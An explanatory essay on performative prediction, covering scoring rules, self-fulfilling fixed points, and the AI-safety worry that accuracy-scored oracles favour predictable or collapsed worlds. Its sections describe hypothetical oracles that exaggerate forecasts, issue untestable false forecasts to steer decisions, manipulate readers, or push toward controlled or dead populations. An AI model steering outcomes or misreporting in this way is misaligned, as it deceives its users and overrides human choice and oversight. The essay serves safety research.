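# Do predictors scored on accuracy favor predictable or collapsed worlds?

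## Forecasts that change what they forecast

A forecast is *performative* when announcing it changes the chance of the event it describes. Economic forecasts move markets, polls influence voters, and a bad credit score makes default more likely by raising the cost of borrowing. A predictor whose forecasts are performative can score well on accuracy in two ways, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) call learning and steering in *Performative Prediction*, a survey of the machine-learning work on the subject. Learning means fitting the world better, and steering means pushing the world into a state that is easier to fit. Some AI safety researchers worry that a powerful predictor might steer toward a frozen, tightly controlled or ruined world, because so little happens there that is hard to predict.

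Suppose every maker of electric scooters trusts the same forecasting system, and a trade journal uses it to estimate how likely the industry is to adopt a new battery standard. If the published forecast is 80%, most firms design for the standard, and 80% is about right, since a rival format or a supply problem could still prevent adoption. If the published forecast is 2%, firms shelve their plans, suppliers don't prepare to produce the parts, and the real chance is 2%. Either forecast would be correct once published, and the state of the industry beforehand doesn't determine which one the system should give.

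### Response functions, scores and entropy

Let p be the probability that the forecaster announces, and let f(p) be the real probability of the event once p is public. The function f is called the *response function*. In the scooter example, f(0.80) = 0.80 and f(0.02) = 0.02. If announcing 50% led to only modest investment and a real chance of 40%, then f(0.50) would be 0.40, and the forecast would be wrong because of its own effect. A forecast with f(p) = p is a *fixed point*, or self-fulfilling forecast. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) use fixed points as their standard of honesty in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, so an honest report matches what the forecaster believes after taking the report's own effect into account.

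A scoring rule turns a probability forecast and an outcome into a number. It is *proper* if an honest report has the best expected score whenever the forecast cannot affect the outcome, and strictly proper if every other report does worse. Two strictly proper rules are standard. If a forecast on a yes-or-no question gave probability q to what actually happened, then

- logarithmic score = ln q
- quadratic score = 2q − (q² + (1 − q)²)

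With more than two outcomes, the bracket in the quadratic score becomes the sum of the squares of all the announced probabilities. Take an event with a real chance of 70%. Under the logarithmic score, a report of 0.7 earns −0.61 on average and a report of 0.9 earns −0.76. Under the quadratic score, the same reports earn 0.58 and 0.50, so exaggerating lowers the average score under both rules. The logarithmic score matters especially in AI because, as Oesterheld and colleagues note, it is the negative of the cross-entropy loss that developers use to train large language models. But the guarantee that honesty scores best assumes the real chance stays at 70%, so it doesn't apply when the report itself changes that chance.

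*Entropy* measures how uncertain an outcome is. For a yes-or-no event with probability q, it equals −q ln q − (1 − q) ln(1 − q). This is 0.69 when q is 50%, 0.50 at 80%, 0.10 at 2%, and zero when the outcome is certain. So in the scooter example, the future in which the standard is abandoned is much more predictable than the other.

### Why a correct public forecast exists, and why there may be several

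The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that economic forecasting was impossible in principle, because any forecast with authority and reach would change economic activity and so invalidate itself. Grunberg and Modigliani answered this argument for prices in *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954), and Herbert Simon answered it for election polls the same year. They showed that a correct public forecast exists as long as the outcome responds continuously to the forecast, meaning that a small change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump.

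For a single probability, the proof can be drawn as a graph, as Hardt and Mendler-Dünner illustrate. With the announced probability p on the horizontal axis and the real probability on the vertical axis, forecasts that match the real probability lie on the diagonal. The curve f starts on or above the diagonal at p = 0, because no probability is below zero, and ends on or below it at p = 1, because none is above one. If f is continuous, it must therefore meet the diagonal somewhere. With three or more outcomes, the same conclusion follows from Brouwer's fixed point theorem, which implies that any continuous map from the set of probability distributions to itself leaves at least one distribution unchanged.

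If f is not continuous, there may be no forecast that comes true. Suppose firms enter a market only when the forecast is below 50%, hoping to have it to themselves, so that f(p) is 0.8 below the threshold and 0.2 at or above it. No single forecast then matches the resulting probability. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, solves this by letting the forecaster randomize. In the example, it could announce forecasts just under and just over 50% equally often, and the event would happen about half the time. Perdomo proves that a learner can find such a predictor efficiently from observed outcomes alone, even when f is discontinuous and initially unknown. The predictor's forecasts are guaranteed to match outcomes on average, under a chosen set of statistical tests.

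Other economists have pointed out limits to the result that a correct public forecast can exist. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, studied a model of exchange under uncertainty and found that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it is based on a very narrow class of data. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, objects that Grunberg and Modigliani's forecaster must know the whole model of the market, including how far people will believe the forecast, and may never find the correct number even though it exists. This objection is fair for human forecasters in 1954, but it is less reassuring for a highly capable predictor with a great deal of data on how people react to it.

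The theorem promises at least one fixed point, and nothing stops the curve from meeting the diagonal again. Oesterheld and colleagues give the case of a newspaper's AI that forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, with depositors reading the forecast before they decide whether to withdraw. Their response function is

f(p) = p − 1.5 (p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

which has fixed points at 10%, 60% and 90%. The middle one is precarious. Announce 70% and the real chance is 71.8%; announce 50% and it is 47.6%. A newspaper that kept revising its forecast to match the last response would drift away from 60% and settle at 90% or at 10%, depending on which side it started.

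For there to be two fixed points, each extra percentage point of forecast between them must, on average, raise the real probability by a full percentage point. That is a demanding condition, and plenty of performative forecasts don't meet it. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) gives two simple models that don't, and suggests inflation and elections as illustrations. In the first, the probability of the outcome moves some fraction α of the way from its original value toward the forecast. Unless α is 1, the original probability is the only fixed point. In the second, extreme forecasts pull the probability back toward 50%, as when supporters of a sure winner stay home. If the original probability was 90%, the only forecast that stays accurate once announced is about 78%.

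Multiple fixed points arise most naturally where people imitate each other. Palacio-Vera separates "trackers", who do what they expect others to do, as in bank runs, from "hermits", who do the opposite, as with traffic jams. A population of hermits makes f slope downward, and a continuous downward-sloping curve meets the diagonal only once, so there is a single fixed point. Technical standards, currencies, bank deposits and arms races involve many trackers, which is some reason to think that multiple fixed points are especially common in questions people care about.

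### The hope for oracles

An *oracle AI* is a system that only answers questions. *Thinking inside the box*, a 2012 paper on how to use and control such systems, treats the design as one response to the difficulty of giving a superintelligent system safe goals. An agent that trades shares or runs a laboratory needs goals, and mistaken goals in a very capable agent could be disastrous. A system that only reports probabilities seems to need no goal beyond getting them right, and people still make the decisions. Proper scoring rules seem to supply the training objective, since they reward honest forecasts on any subject.

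The hope persists under newer names. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory* (Heitzig, 2026) connects it to "Scientist AI", a research programme associated with Yoshua Bengio and aiming to build systems that predict and explain without having goals. Performativity complicates this hope because people would build an oracle to use its answers, and using them changes what happens.

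### The argument in five premises

In a post on the AI Alignment Forum, Rubi Hudson and Johannes Treutlein describe a highly trusted oracle that forecasts the stock market. If it forecasts a rise, people buy and prices rise, and if it forecasts a fall, people sell and prices fall. An oracle that optimizes for accuracy and takes these effects into account has reason to choose whichever forecast would turn out more accurate.

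1. Forecasts influence outcomes.
2. For some important questions, several fixed points exist.
3. The fixed points differ in how predictable their outcomes are.
4. Training or design selects the predictor for its score, and the effect of its forecasts on outcomes counts toward that score.
5. The most predictable outcomes are bad ones.

If all five hold, the predictor will tend to announce the forecast that brings about a bad world, and it will be right.

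Almost nobody disputes the first premise, that forecasts can change what they forecast. King and Mertens (2023), in *Self-fulfilling Prophecy in Practical and Automated Prediction*, collect cases from lending, hiring, medicine and policing. In the best-known one, researchers tested all the children in a school, picked about a fifth of them at random, and told teachers that these children would bloom intellectually. Eight months later, their IQ scores had risen significantly more than those of the other children, though later reviewers have warned against overstating the size of such effects. In the policing case, software forecasts crime in a district, the department sends more patrols, and the patrols record more crime, whether or not more crime takes place. A predictor scored on police records could therefore score well even if the amount of crime had not changed. King and Mertens add that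 self-fulfilling forecasts produce no error signal, so nothing prompts people or machines to look for the mistake.

The second premise holds for some questions but not for many others, for the reason given above about imitation, but the argument can still work without it. Hudson and Treutlein point out that attempts to make the world more predictable could be dangerous even if they never end in a fixed point, and Oesterheld and colleagues prove that a forecaster can sometimes gain by departing from the only fixed point. The problem is clearest when there are multiple fixed points, because the forecaster can then steer the outcome and still be perfectly accurate.

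The third premise needs checking case by case. In the scooter example the entropy gap is large, with 0.10 for the dead standard and 0.50 for the live one. In the bank example there is no gap, because a 10% chance of a run has the same entropy as a 90% chance. Where a gap exists, the usual accuracy scores are better for the more certain outcome.

Most of the technical dispute concerns the fourth premise. The argument assumes that the predictor looks for *performatively optimal* forecasts, which have the highest expected score once their own effects are counted. Training may not produce a predictor that does this. Hudson and Treutlein mainly consider an oracle trained on historical data that its forecasts never affected. They think the data do not determine how the oracle would behave once people started to act on its answers. They call an oracle *consequence-blind* if it chooses its forecast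 without considering the forecast's effects. They regard this as the property to aim for, but say that it is unlikely to arise by default and that they do not know how to train for it.

The fifth premise is more about the world than about predictors, and its supporters have mostly asserted it. Hudson and Treutlein reason that life is fairly chaotic, so the most predictable worlds may be ones in which everyone is dead or controlled by a malign superintelligence. This is plausible for a predictor that has to forecast everything, but much less obvious for one that answers a single narrow question. In that case, the certain outcome could as easily be that everyone adopts a good battery standard.

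### Where the argument came from

Concern about manipulative oracles predates the argument about predictability. Armstrong and O'Rorke (2017), in *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles*, warned that most oracles would have a motive to gain control over the world by manipulating users through their answers. They treated the oracle as an agent with a reward. Armstrong (2019), in *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions*, considered the researcher Paul Christiano's question of whether a plain sequence predictor could replace the reward-driven design, which moved the discussion closer to ordinary machine learning.

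*Predictors as Agents*, a forum post from about the same time, argued that training for prediction alone produces something that behaves like an agent. It imagines a predictor in an AI laboratory where two colleagues, Alice and Bob, suspect each other. If the system forecasts that Alice will denounce Bob, Bob reads this and spreads rumours, and Alice denounces him. If it forecasts that she will support him, Bob makes peace with her and she does. The system outputs whichever forecast leads to the outcome that is easier to predict. In the post's extreme case, the system outputs a speech that makes its listeners repeat it and then kill themselves, because this would make them very predictable. The author later withdrew the argument for reasons related to how training works, but the question stayed open on the forum, and Maxwell (2019) offered a $100 prize on it that October in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic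 ($100 prize)*.

In 2023, Oesterheld and colleagues turned the informal worry into theorems about scoring rules. The most recent restatement, by Heitzig, focuses on how an oracle chooses among self-fulfilling answers. In Heitzig's example, a founder asks an oracle how likely her startup is to succeed, and answers of 10%, 80% and 90% would each prove accurate if given. Heitzig accepts that the answer may change the founder's prospects, since she asked in order to act on it. The problem is that her question gives the oracle no basis for choosing among the three, so it must use other criteria, which might come to include a preference for predictable worlds.

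## How an accuracy score ranks self-fulfilling forecasts

When several answers would be self-fulfilling, an oracle that maximizes an accuracy score gives one with the highest expected score. In Heitzig's startup example, the 80% answer has an average quadratic score of 0.68, while the 10% and 90% answers each average 0.82, so the oracle would never answer 80%.

### Why the extremes win

Let S(p, q) be the expected score for announcing p when the real probability is q. If p stays the same while q varies, S(p, q) is an average of two fixed numbers: the score if the event happens, weighted by q, and the score if it doesn't, weighted by 1 − q. On a graph this is a straight line, and each possible announcement has its own line. Under a proper rule the honest announcement scores best, so the honest score at q is the height of whichever line is highest there. Call it

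G(q) = S(q, q)

Because G follows the highest of many straight lines, it is convex, meaning that its graph can only bend upward. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, prove that, apart from some technical exceptions, a rule is proper exactly when it comes from a convex G, and strictly proper exactly when G is strictly convex, meaning that it has no straight stretches.

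At a fixed point the announced and real probabilities are equal, so the expected score is G(p). For a strictly proper score, G is strictly convex, so between any two points it stays below the higher of its values at those points. The fixed point with the highest expected score for a yes-or-no event is therefore either the lowest or the highest one. In the bank example, with fixed points at 10%, 60% and 90%, the expected quadratic scores are 0.82, 0.52 and 0.82. G also can't take the same value three times, so no strictly proper score can give three or more fixed points the same expected score.

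The preference for extremes comes from the convexity of G, which also makes the score reward knowledge. Suppose an event has an 80% chance if a certain bill passes and a 20% chance if it fails, and the bill is as likely to pass as not. A forecaster who doesn't know whether the bill will pass should say 50%, and scores 0.50 on average under the quadratic score. A forecaster who does know says 80% or 20%, and averages 0.68. Because G is convex, the informed forecaster never does worse on average. Flattening G so that all fixed points scored the same would also remove the reward for being better informed.

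### What a more predictable outcome is worth

Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, split the expected score into a penalty for the uncertainty of the outcome and a penalty for the error in the forecast. For the quadratic score the split is

S(p, q) = 1 − 2q(1 − q) − 2(p − q)²

The last term, the error penalty, is zero when the forecast is honest. The middle term, the uncertainty penalty, remains and shrinks as q approaches 0 or 1. For the logarithmic score, the uncertainty penalty is the entropy, so an honest forecaster's expected score is the negative of the entropy.

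Suppose a question has fixed points at 30% and 98%. Their entropies are 0.611 and 0.098 nats (the unit of entropy when using natural logarithms). A predictor gains 0.513 nats by bringing about the 98% outcome instead of the 30% one, although its forecast would be exactly right in both cases.

That gain is large compared with the penalty for serious errors. Under the logarithmic rule, a forecast of 55% for an event with a 98% chance scores −0.602 on average, slightly better than the −0.611 for a perfect forecast of an event with a 30% chance.

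Statisticians know this problem from comparing forecasters. Gneiting and Raftery warn that when scores come from different sets of situations, they reflect both the forecasters' skill and how predictable the situations were. A method may score better in one region or season only because the weather there is easier to forecast. Meteorologists often try to correct for this by comparing each forecast with a reference, such as the local historical average. Unlike a weather forecaster, a performative forecaster also partly determines the situations on which it is scored.

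With quantities such as prices or inflation rates, the possible gain can be much larger. Here the forecast is a curve showing how likely each value is, and the logarithmic score is the logarithm of the curve's height at the value that occurs. If the quantity follows a bell-shaped (normal) distribution with standard deviation σ, an honest forecast scores on average

−ln σ − 1.419

If an inflation rate has a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, an honest forecast scores −2.11. If the forecast could reduce the standard deviation to 0.2 points, an honest forecast would score 0.19, a gain of 2.30 nats. Every tenfold cut in spread adds the same amount, because ln 10 is 2.30, so the possible gain has no upper limit. By comparison, turning a coin toss into a certainty gains only 0.69 nats.

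The lack of a ceiling comes from the logarithmic score, not from accuracy scores in general. Boeken and colleagues also give the uncertainty penalty for the energy score, which measures how far the forecast's typical values lie from the actual one. For a bell-shaped quantity, this penalty is about 0.56σ. In the inflation example, the first tenfold cut in σ therefore improves the score by 1.02 points, and the next by only 0.10. A predictor trained on the energy score still does better in a steadier world, but it gains little from making an already steady quantity constant.

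Gains also add up across questions. If one announcement raised the chance of each of a thousand independent events from 30% to 98%, the total gain under the logarithmic score would be 513 nats. A predictor scored on many events therefore has more to gain from making the world uniform than one scored on a single question.

### Many possible answers, and lopsided scores

A similar result holds with more than two possible outcomes, where there is no single lowest or highest forecast. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that a self-fulfilling forecast never scores best if it is a weighted average of other self-fulfilling forecasts. Suppose three technical formats compete and four forecasts are self-fulfilling: an even three-way split, and three forecasts that each give a different format an 80% chance and the other two 10% each. The even split is the average of the other three, so it scores below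 at least one of them under every strictly proper score. Under the logarithmic score it falls below all three, because its entropy is 1.10 nats and theirs is 0.64.

For a yes-or-no event, the winner is the fixed point farthest from 50%, which has the lowest entropy, if the score treats "yes" and "no" alike, as the logarithmic and quadratic scores do. With other events or scores, the winner may not have the lowest entropy.

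A lopsided score can reverse the order. One example is the Brier score with one point added whenever the event happens. The Brier score is minus the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (counted as 1 or 0), and is equivalent to the quadratic score. When the forecast can't affect the event, the bonus gives no reason to change the report, so the rule is still strictly proper. Gneiting and Raftery note that this is true of any bonus that depends only on the outcome. But an honest forecaster's expected score is now q², where q is the event's probability, so a fixed point at 50% scores 0.25 and one at 2% scores 0.0004. A predictor maximizing this score would choose the fixed point at 50%.

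Properness determines only what a forecaster should report when it can't influence the outcome, not which outcomes it would prefer to bring about. The logarithmic score, and therefore the cross-entropy loss used to train language models, ranks self-fulfilling forecasts by entropy, lowest first. A different strictly proper score can rank them differently.

### Why exaggeration pays

So far the predictor has chosen only among honest forecasts. A predictor that maximizes its expected score can also choose a dishonest one, and the best choice is usually dishonest. The traditional theory excludes this case by assuming that the forecaster cannot influence the event. Boeken and colleagues cite McCarthy's 1956 paper on the value of information, which states this assumption explicitly.

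The cubic response function from the bank example can represent any yes-or-no event. The table gives the expected scores at its three fixed points and for some dishonest reports.

| Announced | Real chance | Quadratic score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.1% | 0.838 | −∞ |
| 3.1% | 8.2% | 0.844 | −0.314 |
| 5.5% | 8.6% | 0.841 | −0.301 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.820 | −0.325 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.520 | −0.673 |
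| 90% | 90% | 0.820 | −0.325 |
| 97.3% | 93.7% | 0.880 | −0.252 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.892 | −∞ |

Among the honest forecasts, 10% and 90% tie under both scores. Under the quadratic score, however, the best report overall is 100%. Announcing it raises the real chance from 90% to 94.6%, which adds 0.078 points because the outcome is more predictable. The forecast is now wrong by 5.4 percentage points, but that error subtracts only 0.006 points. The logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty when an event forecast as certain fails to happen, so the best report under that score is about 97.3%.

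Exaggeration also breaks the tie between the two honest forecasts, 10% and 90%, which are equally good. Announcing 0% still leaves an 8.1% chance that the event will happen, whereas announcing 100% leaves only a 5.4% chance that it won't. The predictor therefore pushes toward "yes" under both scores.

A predictor that forecasts 90% could not tell from its record that 100% would score better. Suppose it has given the 90% forecast many times, and the event has followed nine times out of ten. On those past cases, 100% would have scored 0.80, less than the predictor's 0.82. The 90% forecast is thus *performatively stable*, meaning that no other forecast scores better on the outcomes that the 90% forecast produces. Announcing 100% would score 0.892, but the predictor can see this only if it accounts for how the announcement changes the outcomes. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to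 echo chambers, where people hear nothing that challenges their beliefs. They also note that the performatively optimal forecast can never score worse than a stable one, since it is by definition the forecast that scores best on the outcomes it produces itself.

A little calculus shows why exaggeration pays in general. Write g for the slope of the honest-score curve G, and use a prime for the rate of change. Oesterheld and colleagues show that as the forecast p rises, the expected score changes at the rate

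g′(p) (f(p) − p) + g(p) f′(p)

The first part is the pull toward accuracy, which is negative when the forecast is too high, positive when it is too low, and zero when it is honest. The second part is the *influence term*, which comes from the forecast's effect on the outcome. It equals g(p), the slope of the honest-score curve, multiplied by f′(p), the amount the real chance changes for each point the forecast changes.

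At a fixed point only the influence term remains, so a small exaggeration raises the score unless that term is zero. Doubling a small exaggeration roughly doubles the gain in predictability and quadruples the penalty for error, so the penalty is negligible at first but eventually offsets the gain. At 90% in the example, the influence term is 1.02 under the quadratic score, so the first percentage point of exaggeration raises the score by about 0.01.

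### How general the result is

Because the cubic function might be a special case, Oesterheld and colleagues prove two general results. First, for any strictly proper score and any fixed point short of certainty, there is a response function that has only that fixed point but gives some other report a higher score. The function can be chosen so that changing the forecast by one percentage point changes the actual probability by less than one point.

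The proof starts with an extreme case in which any forecast becomes the real probability. Every forecast is then honest, and strict convexity guarantees that some other forecast, p′, scores higher than the chosen fixed point. The proof then shifts the real probability slightly away from the forecast and toward the chosen fixed point, which makes that point the only honest forecast. But if the shift is small enough, p′ is only slightly wrong and keeps most of its scoring advantage.

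Their second result is that such cases are the rule. If the response function is drawn at random from smooth functions, without favouring any exact value or slope, the probability is zero that a forecast short of certainty is both a fixed point and performatively optimal. A forecast can be both only if the influence term is zero at the fixed point. For a yes-or-no event, this requires either that the outcome doesn't respond to small changes in the forecast there, or that the fixed point is at the minimum of the honest-score curve, which is at 50% for symmetric scores.

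This second result doesn't establish how large the error is, and it could be tiny. The result also doesn't cover forecasts of exactly 0% or 100%. If announcing that something is certain makes it certain, the announcement is honest and earns the highest possible score under the logarithmic and quadratic rules, so the predictor has no reason to lie about a fully collapsed world. The incentive to exaggerate arises when the predictor can push the outcome toward certainty but can't make it certain.

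An oracle can cause trouble even where there is only one self-fulfilling forecast and that forecast is acceptable, as a construction by Oesterheld and colleagues shows. In one version, the real chance of an event is 2.4% if the forecast is 0%, and it rises by 0.97 points for each point of forecast until both reach 80%. For higher forecasts, the real chance stays at 80%. The only self-fulfilling forecast is 80%, which earns 0.68 under the quadratic score, while announcing 0% earns 0.952. Announcing 0% is off by only 2.4 percentage points, but it lowers the event's chance to 2.4% from the 80% it would have had under an honest forecast.

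Perdomo reaches a similar conclusion from an example with no fixed point. The real chance is one percentage point above the forecast when the forecast is 50% or lower, and one point below it otherwise. Randomizing between 50% and a number just above it again makes the forecasts match outcomes on average, but the expected squared error is about 0.25, essentially the worst possible here. Announcing either 0% or 100% has an expected squared error of 0.01.

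Perdomo and AI safety researchers draw nearly opposite lessons from the example. Perdomo thinks it exposes a weakness in calibration as a standard, and that a good predictor should use its power to steer outcomes. This is hard to dispute if accuracy is the only goal, since an error of 0.01 is better than one of 0.25. Safety researchers object because people usually care about what happens, not only about how well someone predicted it. Perdomo recognizes this too, and says the goals of prediction need rethinking along with the choice of loss function.

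### How large the errors get

The size of the error depends on how much influence the forecast has and on how the score trades predictability against accuracy. For a yes-or-no event, the bound that Oesterheld and colleagues prove for any performatively optimal report comes to

|p − f(p)| ≤ |f′(p)| × |g(p)| / g′(p)

The fraction is the reward for a more predictable outcome divided by the strength of the penalty for error. It is at most 0.5 for the quadratic score and about 0.22 for the logarithmic score. If changing the forecast by one percentage point moves the real chance by at most a quarter of a point, the best report is off by at most 12.5 points under the quadratic score and 5.6 points under the logarithmic score.

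Suppose the response function is a straight line whose only fixed point is 70%, and the real chance moves by a quarter of a point for each point of forecast. Under the quadratic score, the highest-scoring report is 80%, which makes the real chance 72.5%. This forecast is wrong by 7.5 points but scores 0.59, slightly more than the 0.58 for an honest forecast of 70%. Under the logarithmic score, the highest-scoring report is about 77%, which makes the real chance about 72%.

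The incentive shrinks quickly as the forecast's influence falls. If each point of forecast moves the real chance by only a twentieth of a point, the best report under the quadratic score is 71.1%, which is off by about one point and scores 0.0002 higher than an honest report. The difference in score between distant fixed points can be much larger. In the earlier example, the quadratic score is 0.58 at the 30% fixed point and 0.96 at the 98% one. But only a forecast with strong influence can have two fixed points.

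With more influence, the predictor gets its best quadratic score only from extreme forecasts. If the response is a straight line and the real chance moves by more than half a point for each point of forecast, the best report is always 0% or 100%. As influence increases further, the error can shrink because the outcome follows the forecast more closely. When the outcome follows the forecast completely, every forecast is accurate and the predictor has complete control over what happens. A small error is therefore no evidence that the predictor has little influence.

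A predictor's influence depends partly on how much competition it faces. *Performative Power* (Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner, 2022) defines a firm's performative power as the largest average change in people's behaviour it could cause by changing its algorithm. For instance, a video platform might reward creators for making consistent videos so that audiences become easier to predict. Hardt and colleagues prove that a firm with little performative power can do only slightly better than if it fit a model to existing data. In their market model, a monopoly can have a lot of this power, but competition between just two firms with interchangeable services can reduce it to zero. By the same logic, a forecasting system that everyone consults would have a stronger incentive to steer people's behaviour than one of many that people compare, at least if the others don't copy it.

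Oesterheld and colleagues also ran simulations to see how large errors would typically be. They generated 1,000 random response functions for questions with five possible outcomes. For each question, they drew five probability distributions at random and made the real distribution a mixture of these, weighted by the announced probabilities. They then searched for the forecast with the best quadratic score. The search did not finish within two minutes in 52 cases, leaving 948.

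The average distance between the best report and the real distribution was 0.100. For scale, overstating one outcome by seven percentage points and understating another by seven gives a distance of about 0.10. The distance was below 0.076 in half the cases and above 0.138 in a quarter. The best reports were farther from the fixed point, by 0.152 on average, than from the real distribution, because announcing them had also moved the real distribution.

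These figures show that substantial errors don't require a carefully chosen example. But they are weak evidence about any real forecaster, because this way of mixing distributions gives the forecast a lot of influence. The paper's fitted lines imply that the forecast's strongest effect averaged a little over half a point for each point of forecast. The response functions were also linear, and linear functions of this kind have only one fixed point except in degenerate cases. The simulations therefore measure how much a predictor exaggerates, but don't show how it would choose among several self-fulfilling forecasts.

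In the supplement, Oesterheld and colleagues report that the error correlated somewhat more strongly with the fixed point's distance from an even split (0.41) than with the strength of influence (0.31). This fits the theory, since the reward for extra predictability grows as a forecast moves away from an even split. A predictor may therefore exaggerate most on questions that already have a likely answer.

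### What dishonesty costs the people who use the forecast

Pressure for accuracy can therefore make a predictor less honest as well as lead it to steer outcomes. A self-fulfilling forecast produces no error, but exaggeration does. If events that the predictor calls certain happen only 94.6% of the time, a user with enough data will notice.

Users who notice the exaggeration may still be unable to correct for it. They could learn to read "100%" as "about 95%", but they would then act on the lower number, which would change the real chance again. The predictor would face a new response function, and a different exaggeration would score best. Oesterheld and colleagues show that specially built scores can make the error as small as desired for yes-or-no events, but not for questions with three or more outcomes. They also show that a predictor that adjusts its forecasts to outcomes without counting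 its own influence can settle at an honest fixed point.

A false forecast can go untested when it decides which action people take. Boeken and colleagues illustrate this with traffic. If jams on Route A are hard to predict, a forecaster can announce a terrible jam there so that everyone takes Route B, where traffic is easier to predict. The forecast for Route B is accurate, and the false one for Route A is never tested because no one drives there.

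They also give a numerical version, adapted from Othman and Sandholm (2010). A decision-maker chooses between two actions, one with a 50% chance of success and the other with a 25% chance, and takes whichever the forecaster rates higher. If the forecaster is honest, the decision-maker takes the better action, and the forecaster's expected Brier score is −0.25. If the forecaster instead gives the better action a 20% chance and the worse one its true 25%, the decision-maker takes the worse action. This halves the decision-maker's chance of success but raises the forecaster's expected score to −0.19. The false 20% forecast can't be checked because the decision-maker never takes that action.

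## Whether the most predictable worlds are bad ones

The danger of a preference for predictable outcomes depends on what those outcomes are like. In *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points*, Treutlein and Hudson warn that people in the most predictable worlds are more likely to be dead or controlled, but add that making the world as unpredictable as possible would presumably be undesirable too.

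The worry arises because people are hard to predict. Suppose a camera watches an office worker who is equally likely to be in any of eight places each minute. The uncertainty about the worker's position is then 2.08 nats a minute. If a guard orders the worker to stay at one desk, and the worker obeys 99% of the time and otherwise goes to any of the other seven places, the uncertainty falls to 0.08 nats. If the worker dies, it falls to zero, so control removes almost as much uncertainty as death does.

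This shows that dead or tightly controlled people are easy to predict, but not that every predictable world contains such people. Oesterheld and colleagues make the weaker claim that an incentive to bring about low-entropy fixed points is undesirable even if the forecasts are roughly accurate. They would prefer an oracle that chose good fixed points over bad ones, or ideally one that didn't think about its influence at all.

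Entropy also depends on what the forecaster knows. Someone with the timetable can predict most of the movement on a busy railway. Free people might also be fairly predictable to a very capable predictor, which would then gain less accuracy from restricting them. Killing everyone would still leave storms and earthquakes, so a predictor that had to forecast everything would benefit more from controlling the world than from emptying it.

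### How much the question covers

A predictor's score depends only on what it has to forecast. In the scooter example, the predictor scores higher if firms abandon the battery standard, but the rest of the world can stay as unpredictable as before without lowering that score.

Events outside the question matter to a predictor's score only if they could change the answer. If a forecast of 98% is self-fulfilling, the remaining 2% might come from a strike or a change of government, and a predictor that could prevent these would score better. But it would gain at most 0.098 nats, and publishing a single percentage can do little to prevent a strike. The incentive to prevent such events grows as the question covers more of the world.

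| What the predictor forecasts | Uncertainty it could remove | Worlds in which it scores well |
|---|---|---|
| Whether firms adopt a standard | At most 0.69 nats | Near-certain adoption or near-certain abandonment |
| Next year's inflation rate | No fixed limit under the logarithmic score | Stable prices, through good policy or a price freeze |
| Images from a camera in a laboratory | Grows with every image | A still or regimented laboratory, or a covered lens |
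| Everything that happens | Vast | A world with almost no uncontrolled activity |

*Predictors as Agents* describes a predictor that gives probabilities for future video images from a laboratory camera. Every unexpected movement in view lowers its score, so, unlike a predictor of one yes-or-no event, it has a reason to favour regimented behaviour. But its score depends only on the images, so a cap over the lens would make every later image black and give it an almost perfect score without harming anyone. This is less reassuring if the staff would soon remove the cap, because keeping the images black would then require stopping them.

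### Safe and healthy worlds can be predictable too

The usual scores treat a 2% chance of disaster and a 98% chance alike, so nothing in the score itself favours harm.

Ruin may still be the more certain outcome on some questions, because a complicated project usually has more ways to fail than to succeed, and many failures are permanent. An abandoned battery standard, for example, tends to stay abandoned, while a successful one faces new competitors every year. On other questions, people have worked hard to make the good outcome nearly certain. Scheduled passenger flights land safely far more than 99.99% of the time, and an airline in chaos would be much harder to forecast.

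Health also often reduces variation. A healthy person's temperature stays close to 37°C, while an infection makes it rise and fall, so a predictor of body temperature would be more accurate if its patients were well. But a corpse in a refrigerated room can have a steadier temperature than any living body. The same may be true of societies, where ending wars and epidemics would make life more predictable, but removing the remaining uncertainty would mean taking away people's freedom to do unexpected things. If so, a weak preference for predictability could be harmless or even useful, and the danger would come from a predictor with enough influence to maximize predictability.

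### Readers have to go along with the forecast

A predictor that only publishes forecasts can change the world only through people's reactions. Hudson and Treutlein infer that self-fulfilling forecasts will tend to look good to the people who receive them. If the predictor forecasts that its readers will do something and suffer for it, they won't do it, and the forecast will be wrong. The future only has to look good enough for readers to go along with it. The predictor doesn't need to make it look as attractive as possible, which could come at the expense of its actually being good.

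Hudson and Treutlein give two exceptions. Readers may not realize that their own actions will cause the bad outcome, or each of them may have good reason to act on the forecast even though everyone loses. For example, each investor is right to sell when an oracle forecasts a falling market, just as each depositor is right to withdraw money during a bank run.

The second exception is large, because a situation is most likely to have several self-fulfilling forecasts when people do what they expect others to do. People in those situations can see a disaster coming and still contribute to it. A forecast may also harm someone other than its reader. For example, a lender who reads that an applicant will probably default loses little by refusing the loan, but the applicant is harmed. The protection is probably strongest when a forecast is a single number about the reader's own affairs. A predictor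 that writes long reports has many more ways to persuade its readers.

### The way to a collapsed world, and what happens to the score there

A collapsed world may be easy to predict, but the collapse itself could be very hard to predict. Suppose a predictor loses 2 nats a day in ordinary life, but would lose 20 nats a day during a 30-day collapse and nothing after that. Both totals reach 600 nats after 300 days, so the collapse improves the predictor's score only if the score covers a longer period. If later days count for less, the collapse improves the score only if the weights take more than about 200 days to fall by half. The predictor in *Predictors as Agents* does discount later images, but the post doesn't give the rate.

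Asking only about the near future therefore gives some protection, since a predictor that optimizes only tomorrow's score gains nothing from calm next year. This protection disappears if the world is already in turmoil, because collapse may then be no harder to predict than the alternative.

A ruined world might also have nobody left to establish what happened. An inflation forecast, for example, can't be scored unless a statistical office publishes the inflation rate. Whether a predictor gains or loses from unresolved questions depends on where the scoring rule places zero, which ordinarily has no effect on whether honest forecasts score best. Under the logarithmic score, a yes-or-no forecast never scores above zero, so an unresolved question that counts as zero is as good as a perfect forecast. Under the quadratic score, an honest forecast averages at least 0.5, so counting an unresolved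 question as zero lowers the predictor's expected score.

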